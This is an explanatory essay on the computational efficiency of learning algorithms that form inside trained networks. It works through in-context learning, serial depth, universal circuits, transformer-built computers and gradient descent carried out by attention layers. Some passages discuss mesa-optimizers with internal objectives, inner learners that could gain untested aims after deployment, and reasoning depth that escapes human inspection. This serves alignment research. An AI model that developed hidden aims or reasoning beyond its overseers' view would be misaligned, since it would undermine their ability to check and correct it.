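# The computational efficiency of learning algorithms that arise inside trained networks

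## Two learning algorithms, one inside the other

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. Engineers write a training algorithm that adjusts these numbers until the network does its task well. Training involves two algorithms, the one that engineers write and the one that the trained network runs, and sometimes the second is a learning algorithm too. For example, a language model that reads a few sentences containing an invented word and then uses the word correctly has learned something, although its numbers have not changed since training ended.

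Researchers disagree about how much computing power this kind of learning takes. In the essay *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Steven Byrnes argued that a learning algorithm that an automated search finds inside a network would run far slower than the same algorithm in ordinary code, possibly by orders of magnitude. If so, training is unlikely to produce some kinds of AI system, because an alternative that needs less computing power will always be available.

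### A network that plays Pac-Man

Byrnes's example is a network that plays Pac-Man. It receives the pixels on the screen and returns a move. At first its moves are close to random. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly works out whether a small increase or decrease in each of the network's numbers would have improved the score, and shifts every number slightly in the better direction. Gradient descent is the *outer algorithm*, the search or training process that produces another algorithm. The Pac-Man player it produces is the *inner algorithm*. The terms also fit biology, where evolution is the outer algorithm and the algorithm a brain runs is the inner one.

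Gradient descent adjusts the network's *weights*, numbers that stay the same from one screen to the next once training stops. *Activations* are the temporary numbers that the network computes from a particular input. The first layer multiplies the pixels by its weights and adds up the products, the next layer does the same with the results, and so on until the network outputs a move. One run from input to output is a *forward pass*.

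Once trained, this Pac-Man player no longer learns, so it will play its thousandth game no better than its first. Suppose that one of four fruits in the maze is poisonous, and that the poisonous one changes from game to game. A player with a fixed preference among the fruits cannot score well. A network that carries some activations forward from screen to screen can do better. If it loses points by eating a fruit, it can avoid that fruit for the rest of the game. Given enough such games, gradient descent can find weights that implement this procedure. The network is then an *inner learner*, because it improves with data while it runs, without the outer algorithm's help. *Meta-training* means training a network on many different problems so that it becomes an inner learner.

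*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) points out that the inner learner can differ from the algorithm that produced it in its learning rate, its way of updating and its built-in biases. In the fruit game, gradient descent may need thousands of games to train a player that then learns from a single bite.

### Learning from the prompt

Language models are the most familiar inner learners. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) presented OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They used the term *in-context learning* for improvement from examples or text in a model's input, with no change to its weights. They typically placed 10 to 100 worked examples of a task in the input, added a new case and let the model continue the text. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. Larger models gained more from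 the examples than smaller ones did.

They call pre-training on a huge body of text the outer loop and in-context learning the inner loop. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) instead calls the pretrained model the inner loop and describes the examples in the prompt as guiding the outer loop.

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) explains how a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, can behave differently after reading a few examples even though its weights are fixed. A transformer block has an attention layer, which mixes information from different positions in the text, followed by a small network that processes each position separately. Examples in the input change the block's activations, and this is mathematically equivalent to removing the examples and slightly changing the weights of that small network. The weight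 change is "low-rank", meaning that a few vectors describe it completely.

It is less clear how much of this counts as learning. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the examples or only recognises one from its training. The distinction matters for efficiency because recognising a familiar task may take very little computation, while working out an unfamiliar one may take many successive steps.

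### Inner learners and mesa-optimizers

Much of the discussion of inner algorithms uses a narrower term, *mesa-optimizer*. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no search; the optimizer was the person who designed it. When a training process (the "base optimizer") produces a model that is itself an optimizer, the paper calls the model a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word that it translates as "below". In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger explained that search matters so much to the definition because once a model selects among many options by some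 criterion, "that criterion has become an objective of sorts".

Mesa-optimizers are defined by their internal structure, and inner learners by whether they improve with data. The player that avoids the poisonous fruit is only an inner learner, because it follows one simple rule and does no search. A chess network that examines possible continuations before each move, but plays no better after a hundred games, is only a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues count ordinary learning algorithms as optimizers because they search through possible weights, so a network that ran gradient descent within its own activations would be both.

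The boundary is not sharp. Abram Demski notes in *Selection vs Control* that the 2019 definition covers systems that select from a set of options but not those that steer as a thermostat does. Demski's later essay *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* describes a continuum from brute-force search, through methods such as binary search and calculus, to a plain lookup table, and says that a system which has learned to learn "may or may not involve search". *From Frege to chatGPT* uses "mesa-optimization" more loosely, for inner-loop learning in general. With that usage, readers can mistake any evidence of in-context learning for evidence of an inner search for some goal.

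Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, care about inner learners because a system that contains one could acquire abilities or aims after deployment that were not tested during training. This is less of a concern if inner learners are too slow to compete with the alternatives, because developers are then unlikely to end up with one.

### Four kinds of cost

An algorithm can be efficient in one respect and inefficient in another. For an inner learner, arithmetic operations, memory, serial steps and the resources used once to find the algorithm are separate measures of efficiency.

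The *run-time overhead* of an inner algorithm is the amount of computation needed to run it inside a network divided by the amount needed to run it in *explicit code*, meaning a program written in a programming language and compiled for the chip it runs on. This overhead is easiest to count for arithmetic. Each weight in a language model like GPT-3 takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition for every token, which is a word or a piece of one. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, so it performs about 350 billion operations per token. It can add three-digit numbers, with some errors, while a processor can add them in a single instruction, which suggests an overhead in the hundreds of billions. A proper measurement would compare the same algorithm in both forms, but here the network also has to read the question in English and may not be using the ordinary method of addition.

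Memory must hold both the weights and whatever the inner learner picks up as it runs. A transformer stores two vectors per layer for each token it has read, so that later tokens can refer back to them. GPT-3 has 96 layers, vectors of 12,288 numbers and a maximum input of 2,048 tokens, so it can store about 4.8 billion numbers this way. It has about 36 times as many weights, which is where gradient descent stores its results. Later models accept far longer inputs, but input length is still limited, and Byrnes gave this limit as one reason why GPT-3 could not keep expanding its knowledge without further training.

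*Serial depth* is the number of computing steps that must happen one after another, however many processors are available. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) makes this precise by breaking a network down into operations on at most two numbers and measuring the longest path from input to output. Adding four numbers takes two steps, one to add them in pairs and one to add the two sums. In general, adding *n* numbers takes about log₂ *n* steps.

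A small worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer takes two steps, a multiplication and a simple function that sets negative values to zero. The second takes four, because adding up four products takes two more. The output layer multiplies and adds, which takes three, so the network's depth is nine steps. The same method gives upper bounds of 4,490 steps for the smallest Gemma 3 language model analysed and 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to the largest model's bound. In a recurrent network, which passes its state from each token to the next, depth grows in proportion to the length of the text.

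For a standard transformer, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the number of activations per token in each layer, and S is the length of the text in tokens. The brackets mean rounding up. GPT-3's depth is about 8,000, so most of its 350 billion operations per token run in parallel rather than in sequence. Depth has grown slowly in openly released models since GPT-3, and Sheffield and colleagues found none that reasons in text and has a depth above 17,000.

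This constrains an inner learner, because learning is often sequential. Each update in gradient descent starts from the result of the previous one, so a million updates will not fit into 8,000 sequential steps. A model can get more steps by writing out its reasoning and reading it back. Sheffield and colleagues measure only the depth between readable pieces of text, since they are concerned with reasoning that people cannot inspect, but a count of total computation also includes the steps that pass through text. A model can also get more steps by running the same layers repeatedly. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), a looped network predicted strings from unfamiliar formal languages better than an ordinary 12-layer network did, but it was also twice as wide, so looping may not explain all of the improvement.

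Finding the algorithm also takes compute, which for an inner learner means training. Byrnes rightly treats this separately from the run-time penalty, because developers train the network only once. If training takes F units of compute and each use takes r, the average over n uses is F/n + r, and the first term shrinks as n grows. Doing a large computation once so that each later use needs little compute is called *amortisation*. An inner learner that took an enormous amount of compute to train can still be efficient overall if enough people use it, but more use does not reduce r.

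### What an inner learner competes with

These resource requirements are high or low only relative to those of an alternative. An inner learner matters only if it can compete with whatever would otherwise be used, and that depends on the decision being made.

An engineer deciding what to deploy may be able to choose between the network and explicit code for the same algorithm. Run-time overhead is the right measure for that choice, provided that somebody knows how to write the code. Gradient descent, however, only adjusts the weights of one fixed architecture, so it cannot produce a compiled program instead. Training could therefore still produce an inner learner a thousand times slower than explicit code, if no other setting of the weights performed better.

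A developer with new data must choose between putting the data in the model's input and running the outer algorithm again to change the weights. Brown and colleagues reported that retraining a model for a new task typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, while in-context learning used a few dozen. In 2020 retraining still usually gave much better results, although GPT-3 scored 71.2% on TriviaQA without retraining, which equalled or beat the scores of retrained models that also had to answer without looking anything up. Byrnes expected that developers of human-level AI would keep the outer algorithm running while the system was in use, and so would not need a powerful inner learner.

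During training, the main alternative to an inner learning algorithm is a network that already holds the answer in its weights and has nothing to learn. Byrnes observed that the more information an inner algorithm starts with, the less it gains by learning. Experiments partly support this. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small models on artificial data where a model could succeed by using either the examples in its input or information stored in its weights. The first strategy, in-context learning, appeared and then, in many runs, faded as training continued. A follow-up, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), found that a hybrid strategy using both the weights and the context replaced it. The two strategies share some circuitry,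 so the hybrid first helps in-context learning emerge and later displaces it.

Displacement is not inevitable, since in-context learning lasted in one set-up in the 2025 experiments. Whether it lasts depends a good deal on the training data. In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed a simplified model with a gate that chooses between a prediction from the weights and one from the context, and worked out which properties of the data favour each. The fruit game is an extreme case. The poisonous fruit changes with every game, so there is no fixed answer for the weights to store, and the network must still learn within each game however long it is trained.

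## Running any algorithm on one fixed machine

Gradient descent can only produce an inner learner that runs on the arithmetic operations of the network it trains. In section 3 of *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes argues that these operations will often suit the inner algorithm badly, causing a large run-time overhead. The argument is about processor instructions and applies to any algorithm, whether or not it learns.

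### Byrnes's argument from processor instructions

Byrnes imagines two identical computers running trained networks that have the same architecture but different weights. One network might predict English words and the other the pixels of an image. The two computers execute almost exactly the same processor instructions in the same order. For example, both copy 32 bits from one part of memory to another, then multiply the contents of the same two registers. The numbers in the registers differ, and occasionally an instruction differs too, because many networks set negative values to zero and the negative values occur in different places.

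Two ordinary programs have much less in common. Byrnes's examples are the fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies, and quicksort, which sorts a list by repeatedly dividing it into smaller and larger items. One might run on four processor cores and the other on one, or one might use the graphics chip and the other the main processor.

This is because the programs were compiled differently. Programmers wrote the Fourier transform and quicksort as separate source code, and a compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions, produced a suitable plan for each. For the two networks, engineers wrote one piece of source code describing the architecture, and the compiler turned it into one plan that works for every setting of the weights, so the plan stays the same when training changes them.

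Two computers can run quicksort and the Fourier transform while their processors execute nearly the same instructions, if both simulate the same universal Turing machine with a different program on its tape. A universal Turing machine is a very simple imaginary computer that reads a description of any program from a long tape and carries it out, moving along the tape one cell at a time. Byrnes expects both programs to run slower this way, "probably by many orders of magnitude".

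In principle, the algorithm inside a trained network could also be made to run much faster. Byrnes imagines a "superintelligent compiler" that can examine any trained network, work out what algorithm its weights implement and rewrite that algorithm as efficient code. Given a recurrent network with 3 trillion weights, the compiler might find a convoluted imitation of random-access memory, in which a program can read any cell directly by its address. It would then use the chip's own memory instead, and the algorithm would run a billion times faster. That figure is illustrative but not absurd, because a recurrent network of that size performs about 3 trillion multiplications per step, and a billionth of that is 3,000 operations, enough for a few memory reads. Byrnes did not expect anyone to have such a compiler before human-level AI.

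An algorithm found by training takes whatever form the network's architecture allows. If the network has to sort a list, and the programmers did not foresee this, gradient descent may build a sorting procedure out of matrix multiplications. The chip has very fast instructions for comparing two numbers and copying strings of bits, but the network makes no direct use of them. Byrnes concludes that a search over large recurrent networks can find any algorithm, but will not find most algorithms in an efficient form.

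Byrnes makes an exception for work that suits matrix multiplication. One example is the work done by a Hopfield network, a model of memory that recovers a stored pattern from a partial or damaged version. The update rule of one type of Hopfield network is equivalent to the attention mechanism in a transformer. So if training a transformer produces an inner algorithm that needs this kind of memory, that part of the algorithm will run very efficiently.

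An AI system with human-level abilities may need several very different kinds of calculation, however, and Byrnes thinks that this makes a poor fit somewhere more likely. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, combined recurrent networks, attention, a mechanism for pointing at items in a list and several reinforcement-learning rules. Byrnes describes the brain in the same way, with different circuits for replaying memories, for reinforcement learning and for other jobs. A single unsuitable part can slow down the whole system. If part *k* takes a fraction f_k of the running time in explicit code, and has an overhead of c_k inside the network, then:

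overall overhead = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + f₃c₃ + …

Suppose a system has ten parts that take equal time in explicit code. If nine of them run inside the network with no overhead and the tenth runs 100,000 times slower, the whole system runs about 10,000 times slower.

Byrnes ends the section by comparing two projects to find a learning algorithm capable of human-level intelligence, one through a giant automated search and the other through human design. If both succeed, the human-designed algorithm will run faster, "possibly by orders of magnitude", and its designers will also have saved the computing power needed for the search. Byrnes is more confident in the essay's introduction, where he predicts a penalty of "many orders of magnitude". He accepts that the automated search could still win if people are not clever enough to design the algorithm themselves.

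### A reply about the choice of architecture

A commenter on the essay agreed that a network might lose some efficiency, but not a lot. Engineers can choose an architecture that suits the most efficient hardware they can build, and the network can then learn during training to use the operations that this architecture performs efficiently.

The commenter suggested making the question precise by finding the best fixed, uniform circuit layout that can do both a Fourier transform and quicksort, then comparing the resources it needs with those of a circuit that does only one. For two algorithms the overhead is at most about twofold, because a designer can put two separate circuits side by side and leave one idle. With this approach the overhead rises to threefold for three algorithms and a thousandfold for a thousand, so a good general layout has to share parts between algorithms. The commenter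 expected that such a layout could run "basically any algorithm that anyone cares about" with an overhead well below tenfold.

The same commenter was less optimistic about finding the algorithm. They took weak progress in meta-training as a sign that a fully automated approach would take something like 10³³ operations instead of 10²⁸. That estimate is for the compute needed for training, not the run-time overhead.

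Byrnes replied that a plain LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, would run a tree search very inefficiently. Anticipating the objection that nobody would use a plain LSTM, Byrnes agreed that engineers will use better architectures, but wrote that this means people are improving learning algorithms by design, as they always have. The disagreement is therefore partly about who deserves the credit. If engineers give a network an efficient memory because they know that learning requires one, Byrnes counts this as human design. The commenter makes a stronger claim, which implies that engineers can choose one general layout without knowing which algorithm training will find.

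### What universal machines cost

Computer scientists have studied the overhead of universal machines since the 1960s and found that it depends heavily on the machine. The Turing machine in Byrnes's example is close to the worst choice. Its head moves one cell at a time, so going between two random positions on a tape of about a million cells takes about 350,000 moves on average, while a machine with random-access memory can do it in one instruction.

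A universal machine with two tapes is much faster than one with a single tape. Fred Hennie and Richard Stearns proved in 1966 that a two-tape machine can simulate *T* steps of a machine with any fixed number of tapes in time proportional to *T* log *T*. Simulating random-access memory on tapes is harder, and Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow's 1973 bound grows with the square of the running time. A universal machine that has random-access memory can interpret any program for a similar machine while slowing it by only a constant factor, however long the program runs. An ordinary processor, for example, is a fixed machine that runs both quicksort and the Fourier transform.

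Universality alone therefore does not explain a slowdown of many orders of magnitude. The more serious restriction is that a neural network performs the same sequence of operations whatever the data. A processor running quicksort compares two numbers and uses the result to select its next step, whereas a network has to compute both possible next steps and keep one of the results.

Leslie Valiant's universal circuits, published in 1976, are the closest theoretical match to the commenter's question. A circuit consists of simple gates joined by wires, and a universal circuit has extra switches that can be set to make it imitate any circuit up to a given size. Valiant's design uses about 4.75 × *n* log₂ *n* gates and switches to imitate *n* gates, which is about 95 per original gate for a circuit of about a million gates (2²⁰). Better designs can reduce the constant but not remove the logarithm,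 because specifying where each wire goes takes about log₂ *n* bits.

An overhead of 95 is well above the commenter's figure, but it applies to circuits of single-bit gates with completely arbitrary wiring. The overhead is smaller if each unit does a larger computation. For example, a 32-bit multiplier takes roughly 6,000 simple gates to build, and a switch for 32-bit numbers takes about 128. If multipliers replace the single-bit gates, the 95 switches for each multiplier add about 12,000 gates. By this rough count, a universal circuit made of multipliers is only about three times as large as a circuit built for one purpose.

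Memory is harder to provide with fixed wiring. To read one of a million cells at an address the program has just computed, a fixed circuit needs a path from every cell. In matrix form, the address is a list of a million numbers, all zero except for a one at the right place, and the circuit multiplies this list by the contents of memory. This takes a million multiplications, while a processor needs only a single load instruction. Byrnes's example of a network that imitates random-access memory is therefore a good one, at least for architectures with no built-in lookup.

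### Sorting and transforming a million numbers

The commenter's two test cases, sorting and the Fourier transform, are simple enough to work out for a list of 2²⁰ numbers, or 1,048,576.

A good sorting program needs about 20 million comparisons. Quicksort needs about 26 million on average. Both choose each comparison in the light of earlier ones, which a fixed sequence of operations cannot do. A *sorting network* avoids this difficulty. It consists of comparators, each of which takes two numbers from fixed positions and puts the smaller one first, and the positions never depend on the data. Kenneth Batcher described a design called the bitonic sorter in 1968. For *n* numbers, where *n* is a power of two, it needs:

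comparators = (n/4) × log₂ n × (log₂ n + 1)

A bitonic sorter for 2²⁰ numbers uses 110 million comparators, between five and six times the number of comparisons a good sorting program makes. The comparators are arranged in 210 stages, and those within a stage can all work at once, so on parallel hardware the sorter may well finish before a program that makes fewer comparisons one after another.

A Fourier transform converts a list of *n* numbers into another list of the same length, and each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. Computing it directly, as one multiplication by a dense matrix (one in which any entry may be non-zero), takes *n*² multiply-adds, about 1.1 × 10¹² in this case. The fast Fourier transform obtains the same result in 20 stages. Each stage combines the numbers in pairs using a small calculation called a butterfly, for a total of about 10 million butterflies. The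 dense matrix therefore takes about 100,000 times as many steps. Chips do arithmetic perhaps ten or more times faster in their matrix units than elsewhere, but most of the gap remains.

The fast Fourier transform needs no decisions as it runs, so it suits fixed wiring. It also pairs numbers in much the same pattern as the bitonic sorter, at distances that are powers of two. A designer could build one row of 524,288 units, each able to do a butterfly or a comparison, with switches to set the distance between paired numbers. Twenty passes through that row would compute a Fourier transform, apart from a final reordering, and 210 passes would sort a list. The overhead would be small for the transform and roughly fivefold for sorting, in line with what the commenter expected.

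The bitonic sorter needs far more arithmetic if every stage is a dense layer. A network can compare two numbers *a* and *b* by computing *a* − *b* and setting the result to zero if it is negative. Subtracting this value from *a* gives the smaller number, and adding it to *b* gives the larger. Each stage of the sorter then takes two matrices with 2³⁹ entries each. Nearly all the entries are zero, but the hardware multiplies by them anyway, so the 210 stages take about 2.3 × 10¹⁴ multiply-adds.

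| Task, for 2²⁰ numbers | Good ordinary program | Fixed wiring in pairs | Dense matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 2 × 10⁷ comparisons | 1.1 × 10⁸ comparators | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ multiply-adds |
| Fourier transform | 10⁷ butterflies | 10⁷ butterflies | 1.1 × 10¹² multiply-adds |

Byrnes's "many orders of magnitude" is accurate for the dense matrices, and the commenter's "<<10x" is roughly right for the fixed wiring. Transformers do not quite match either case. Their dense matrices act on one token's activations at a time, which limits the waste, and attention moves information between tokens. But standard attention computes a score for every pair of tokens. With one number per token, even a single stage of the bitonic sorter would require about 10¹² scores to match each number with its partner.

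Sorting networks can also reduce the computation needed for memory access when many addresses are available in advance. The program can sort a million requests together with a million memory cells, which puts each request beside the cell it refers to, and then sort everything back. The two sorts take about 460 comparators per request instead of a million multiplications. This does not help an algorithm that needs the result of one read before it can choose the next address, as when a program follows a chain of links through a database.

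### Computers made from transformer weights

Researchers have also built general-purpose computers out of transformers, which makes it possible to estimate the overhead for a real architecture. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) chose the weights by hand and fed the network's output back in as its next input. The input is a sequence of columns of numbers, divided into a list of commands, a memory and a scratchpad for intermediate results. Each column includes a code for its position, and the commands use these codes as addresses.

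The simplest computer built by Giannou and colleagues has a single instruction, SUBLEQ, with three addresses, A, B and C. It subtracts the number at A from the number at B, stores the result at B, and jumps to the command at C if the result is zero or less. This instruction is enough to write any program. A transformer with 9 layers carries it out once per pass. Attention copies the command and the two numbers into the scratchpad, later layers do the subtraction, and the last layers store the result and determine the next command. A longer program takes more passes but no more layers. With a more flexible instruction, they needed 13 layers to invert matrices and also 13 to train a small neural network by gradient descent inside the transformer.

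The construction was designed to show what a transformer can compute. Its speed was not measured, but we can estimate it roughly. In each layer, each attention head (a unit that does one lookup per column) scores every column against every other. With 1,000 columns, 2 heads and 9 layers, the transformer computes 18 million scores to run one instruction, which consists of a subtraction and a jump. Almost all of these scores are irrelevant to the result, because the instruction refers to only a few columns.

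In *Loom*, Turkcan describes a more practical machine of the same kind. It has 22 instructions and 8 layers, and it runs programs written in C, including a Sudoku solver, the game Snake and parts of Doom. Turkcan derived the weights mathematically, without training. Each pass through the network executes one instruction. The machine's state has a fixed size, so the computation per instruction does not grow as the program runs. But the standard version has 4.7 million weights and 1,024 columns, so a single instruction on 8-bit numbers takes nearly 5 billion multiply-adds if the hardware applies every weight to every column.

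Other researchers have written compilers that turn programs into transformer weights, mainly to study what transformers can represent. *ALTA* presents one that can handle loops and uses it to build transformers that add numbers of any length. Tools like this start from an algorithm that somebody already understands, which is the opposite of what Byrnes's superintelligent compiler would do. Turkcan lists a 2026 project that does work in that opposite direction, *Weights to Code*, which extracts executable programs from trained transformers.

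### Percepta's interpreter

The best available speed measurement comes from the AI company Percepta. Percepta's *Field Notes* (2026) announced in March that its researchers had built a computer inside a transformer and used it to run C programs for millions of steps. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) explains the design. The transformer's weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a simple instruction set that C can be compiled to. The program goes into the prompt, and the transformer executes it by writing a record of each step. To add 3 and 5, it writes the four bytes of 3 and a token that completes the instruction, does the same for 5, and then writes the four bytes of the sum. No instruction takes more than five tokens.

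A transformer cannot change what it has already written, so this computer has no memory cells to overwrite. When a program needs the value at some address, the transformer uses attention to find where in the record it last stored that value. In each layer, the transformer stores two vectors for each earlier token, a *key* and a *value*, and computes a *query* for the current token. An earlier token's score is the dot product of its key and the query, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. In Tzamos's design, attention returns the value of the token with the highest score.

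Two numbers per key are enough to look up an address. A token that stores something at address *j* has the key (2j, −j²), and a token that needs the contents of address *i* has the query (i, 1). The score is then:

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

This is highest when *j* equals *i*. With *i* = 3, for example, addresses 1 to 5 score 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5. (A copy of the article prints the key as (2j, j²), with the minus sign missing. With that key, the largest address would always win.)

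In a standard transformer, every lookup computes a score for every earlier token. Each attention head therefore computes a million scores for the millionth token, and about 500 billion over a run of a million tokens. Tzamos and colleagues found a shortcut that works because the keys have only two entries. Each key can be treated as a point on a plane and the query as a direction, and the best match is the point farthest in that direction. This point is always on the *convex hull*, the outline a rubber band would make around all the points. Along that outline the scores rise to one peak and then fall, so a program can find the peak by repeatedly halving the range it searches. That takes about 20 steps for a million points, or about 20 million steps per head over the whole run.

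The article's claim that attention becomes "exponentially faster" refers to this change from linear to logarithmic time per lookup. The article does not compare the interpreter with ordinary code, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. The transformer produces more than 30,000 tokens a second on an ordinary processor, or about 6,000 instructions a second at five tokens per instruction. A single processor core can execute about 3 billion native instructions a second, so the transformer is about 500,000 times slower. If most instructions took only one token, it would be about 100,000 times slower. The transformer solved a famously hard Sudoku in just under three minutes. At the 500,000 ratio, the same program would take less than a millisecond in native code.

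The published architecture suggests that most of the time goes to dense matrix multiplication. It has 7 layers with 36 activations per token, which gives about 64,000 weights, not counting those used for token input and output. Five tokens therefore take about 320,000 multiply-adds, which is close to the overhead estimated from the speed. The lookups now take little computation, at about 20 steps for each of the 126 heads. The transformer does all the matrix multiplication for every token, even if the instruction only adds two small numbers.

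Percepta's result partly supports both sides of the 2021 exchange. The shortcut for attention shows how much computation a suitable architecture can save. After a million tokens, scoring every key would take about 250 million multiplications per token, while the shortcut takes about 2,500 simple steps. This is the kind of saving the commenter had in mind, and engineers can make it without knowing which algorithm the weights implement. According to Tzamos, the shortcut could in principle speed up any transformer whose keys have only two entries. The result also supports Byrnes, because the remaining overhead is about 10⁵, far more than the commenter's tenfold.

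That overhead does not directly apply to inner algorithms that arise in training, because Percepta's weights almost certainly came from a compiler. Percepta's code page offers a tool, transformer-vm, to "compile programs directly into transformer weights", and the tool includes the same convex-hull method. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* (austegard.com) also interprets the claim as being about compiled weights. Tzamos is ambiguous, writing that the model "learns" the interpreter but also mentioning "compilation machinery" for generating the weights, and Turkcan describes the method as unspecified.

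*llm-as-computer*, an independent reconstruction by oaustegard, reports much higher speeds. It gives 2.1 to 3.1 million steps a second for a version in Python and 67 to 126 million for one in Mojo, a faster language. Against 3 billion native instructions a second, the Mojo version's overhead would be only a factor of 24 to 45. But a transformer of Percepta's size would have to perform trillions of multiply-adds a second to reach that speed, far more than a single processor core can. The Mojo program probably skips most of the matrix arithmetic and computes the same results more directly. If so, its speed is weak evidence of how much computation an algorithm needs when it runs inside a network.

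An interpreter is also a demanding test because, for every step of the program, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and find the data before doing any useful work. A network whose weights implement a single algorithm can skip most of this. A transformer that only sorted lists, for example, would not need to read a sorting program from its prompt, so its overhead could be much smaller than 10⁵.

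A language model can avoid the overhead for ordinary programs by writing code and passing it to an external interpreter. Tzamos regards this as a limitation, because the model gives up control and receives only the answer, not the intermediate steps. Few alternatives are faster, though, because the program runs as explicit code. This approach is less useful to an inner learner whose knowledge is spread over thousands of activations, because an external program can use only what the model writes down.

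### Whether training finds an efficient form

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent may not find them. Giannou and colleagues warn that their method of setting weights "shares no similarities" with how developers train real language models. However, Turkcan cites a 2025 proof by Back de Luca and colleagues that two-layer networks can learn to carry out binary addition, multiplication and an instruction much like SUBLEQ without errors. Learning one instruction from examples is still much easier than discovering a whole learning algorithm.

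Training may also find a different algorithm that does the same job. The run-time overhead of following the usual steps can then make the network look less efficient than it is. Giannou and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Liu and colleagues of finite automata, simple machines that update their state each time they read a symbol. Running an automaton in the obvious way takes one step per symbol. Liu and colleagues found that, for some families of automata, a shallow transformer can compute exactly the same result with far fewer layers than symbols, and that ordinary training can find these shortcuts. Such shortcuts probably do not exist for every automaton, because their existence would contradict widely held beliefs about which problems computers can solve in parallel.

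Gradient descent favours whatever lowers the training error, and a procedure that needs fewer layers is easier to fit into a network of fixed depth. A trained network is therefore unlikely to contain a copy of quicksort. If it sorts, it probably uses a method suited to matrix products and attention, and a fair comparison would be between that method and the best explicit code for the same task. Learning algorithms suit a network better than sorting does, because much of the work in many of them, including gradient descent on a neural network, is matrix multiplication.

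## Gradient descent carried out inside a transformer's layers

Linear regression with one input and one output fits the rule y = wx to a set of examples, and learning means finding the weight w. A transformer can do this by gradient descent within a single forward pass, using almost the same arithmetic as explicit code. The overhead is larger when the model being trained inside the transformer is a neural network, but better designs have greatly reduced it.

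### One attention layer as one gradient step

Suppose a prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the query 3. The examples follow the rule y = 2x, so the correct answer is 6. Gradient descent on the model y = wx starts with the weight w = 0 and predicts 0 for both examples, which is too low by 2 and 4. It multiplies each error by its input and adds the results, which gives 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises to 1.0 and the prediction for the query becomes 3.0.

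An attention layer can produce the same prediction without computing w. Each example is one token, with its input as the key and its output as the value, and the last token's query is 3. The scores are 1 × 3 and 2 × 3. The layer multiplies each value by its score, adds the results and scales the total by 0.1:

0.1 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 3.0

Gradient descent multiplies outputs by inputs and brings in the query at the end, while attention starts by multiplying inputs by the query. The result is the same. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proved that this works for any number of inputs and outputs. They used *linear attention*, which leaves out the softmax, a step in standard attention that turns the scores into positive shares adding up to one. (They also divide the learning rate by the number of examples, so a step size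 of 0.1 is a learning rate of 0.2 in their notation.)

Each additional layer can perform another step of gradient descent. The layer also subtracts from each example's output the part that the new weight predicts, so 2 becomes 1 and 4 becomes 2. A second identical layer then adds 0.1 × (1 × 1 × 3 + 2 × 2 × 3) = 1.5 to the prediction, for a total of 4.5. Ordinary gradient descent gives the same answer after two steps, when w is 1.5.

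For this task the overhead is close to 1. Most of von Oswald and colleagues' experiments used ten examples with ten inputs each. At that size, one gradient step in explicit code takes 100 multiply-adds to find the errors and 100 to find the weight change, and the prediction takes 10 more. Linear attention can also do this in 210 multiply-adds. Because linear attention has no softmax, a program can add up the products of keys and values first and then multiply the total by each token's query, which is the order that gradient descent uses.

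This count leaves out the fixed matrices that extract the key, value and query from each token. These matrices are mostly zeros, but standard hardware multiplies by every entry. With those multiplications included, the layer takes about 7,600 multiply-adds, 36 times as many as explicit code. For large problems with as many outputs as inputs, the ratio falls to about 12. Byrnes made an exception for work that suits matrix multiplication, and linear regression is a clear example.

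### The cost of a larger inner model

Training a neural network changes its weights, but a transformer's own weights are fixed while it runs. A transformer that trains a second network inside itself must therefore hold that network's weights in its activations. Panigrahi, Malladi and colleagues (2023), in *Trainable Transformer in Transformer*, call the outer network the simulator and the inner one the auxiliary model. The simulator runs the auxiliary model on some training text, computes the gradient, updates the auxiliary weights and runs the updated model on the rest of the text.

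Simulating even simple operations inside a transformer takes a lot of computation. In explicit code, the dot product of two lists of 768 numbers takes 768 multiply-adds. In one earlier design, the simulator uses an attention module with 1.7 million parameters to copy the auxiliary weights into the same token as the data, then multiplies the two lists with a feedforward network that has another 4.7 million. A feedforward network has no instruction for multiplying two activations, so it approximates the product using the curvature of its activation function. This method comes from *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (2022) by Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, who showed around the same time as von Oswald's group that transformers can carry out gradient descent.

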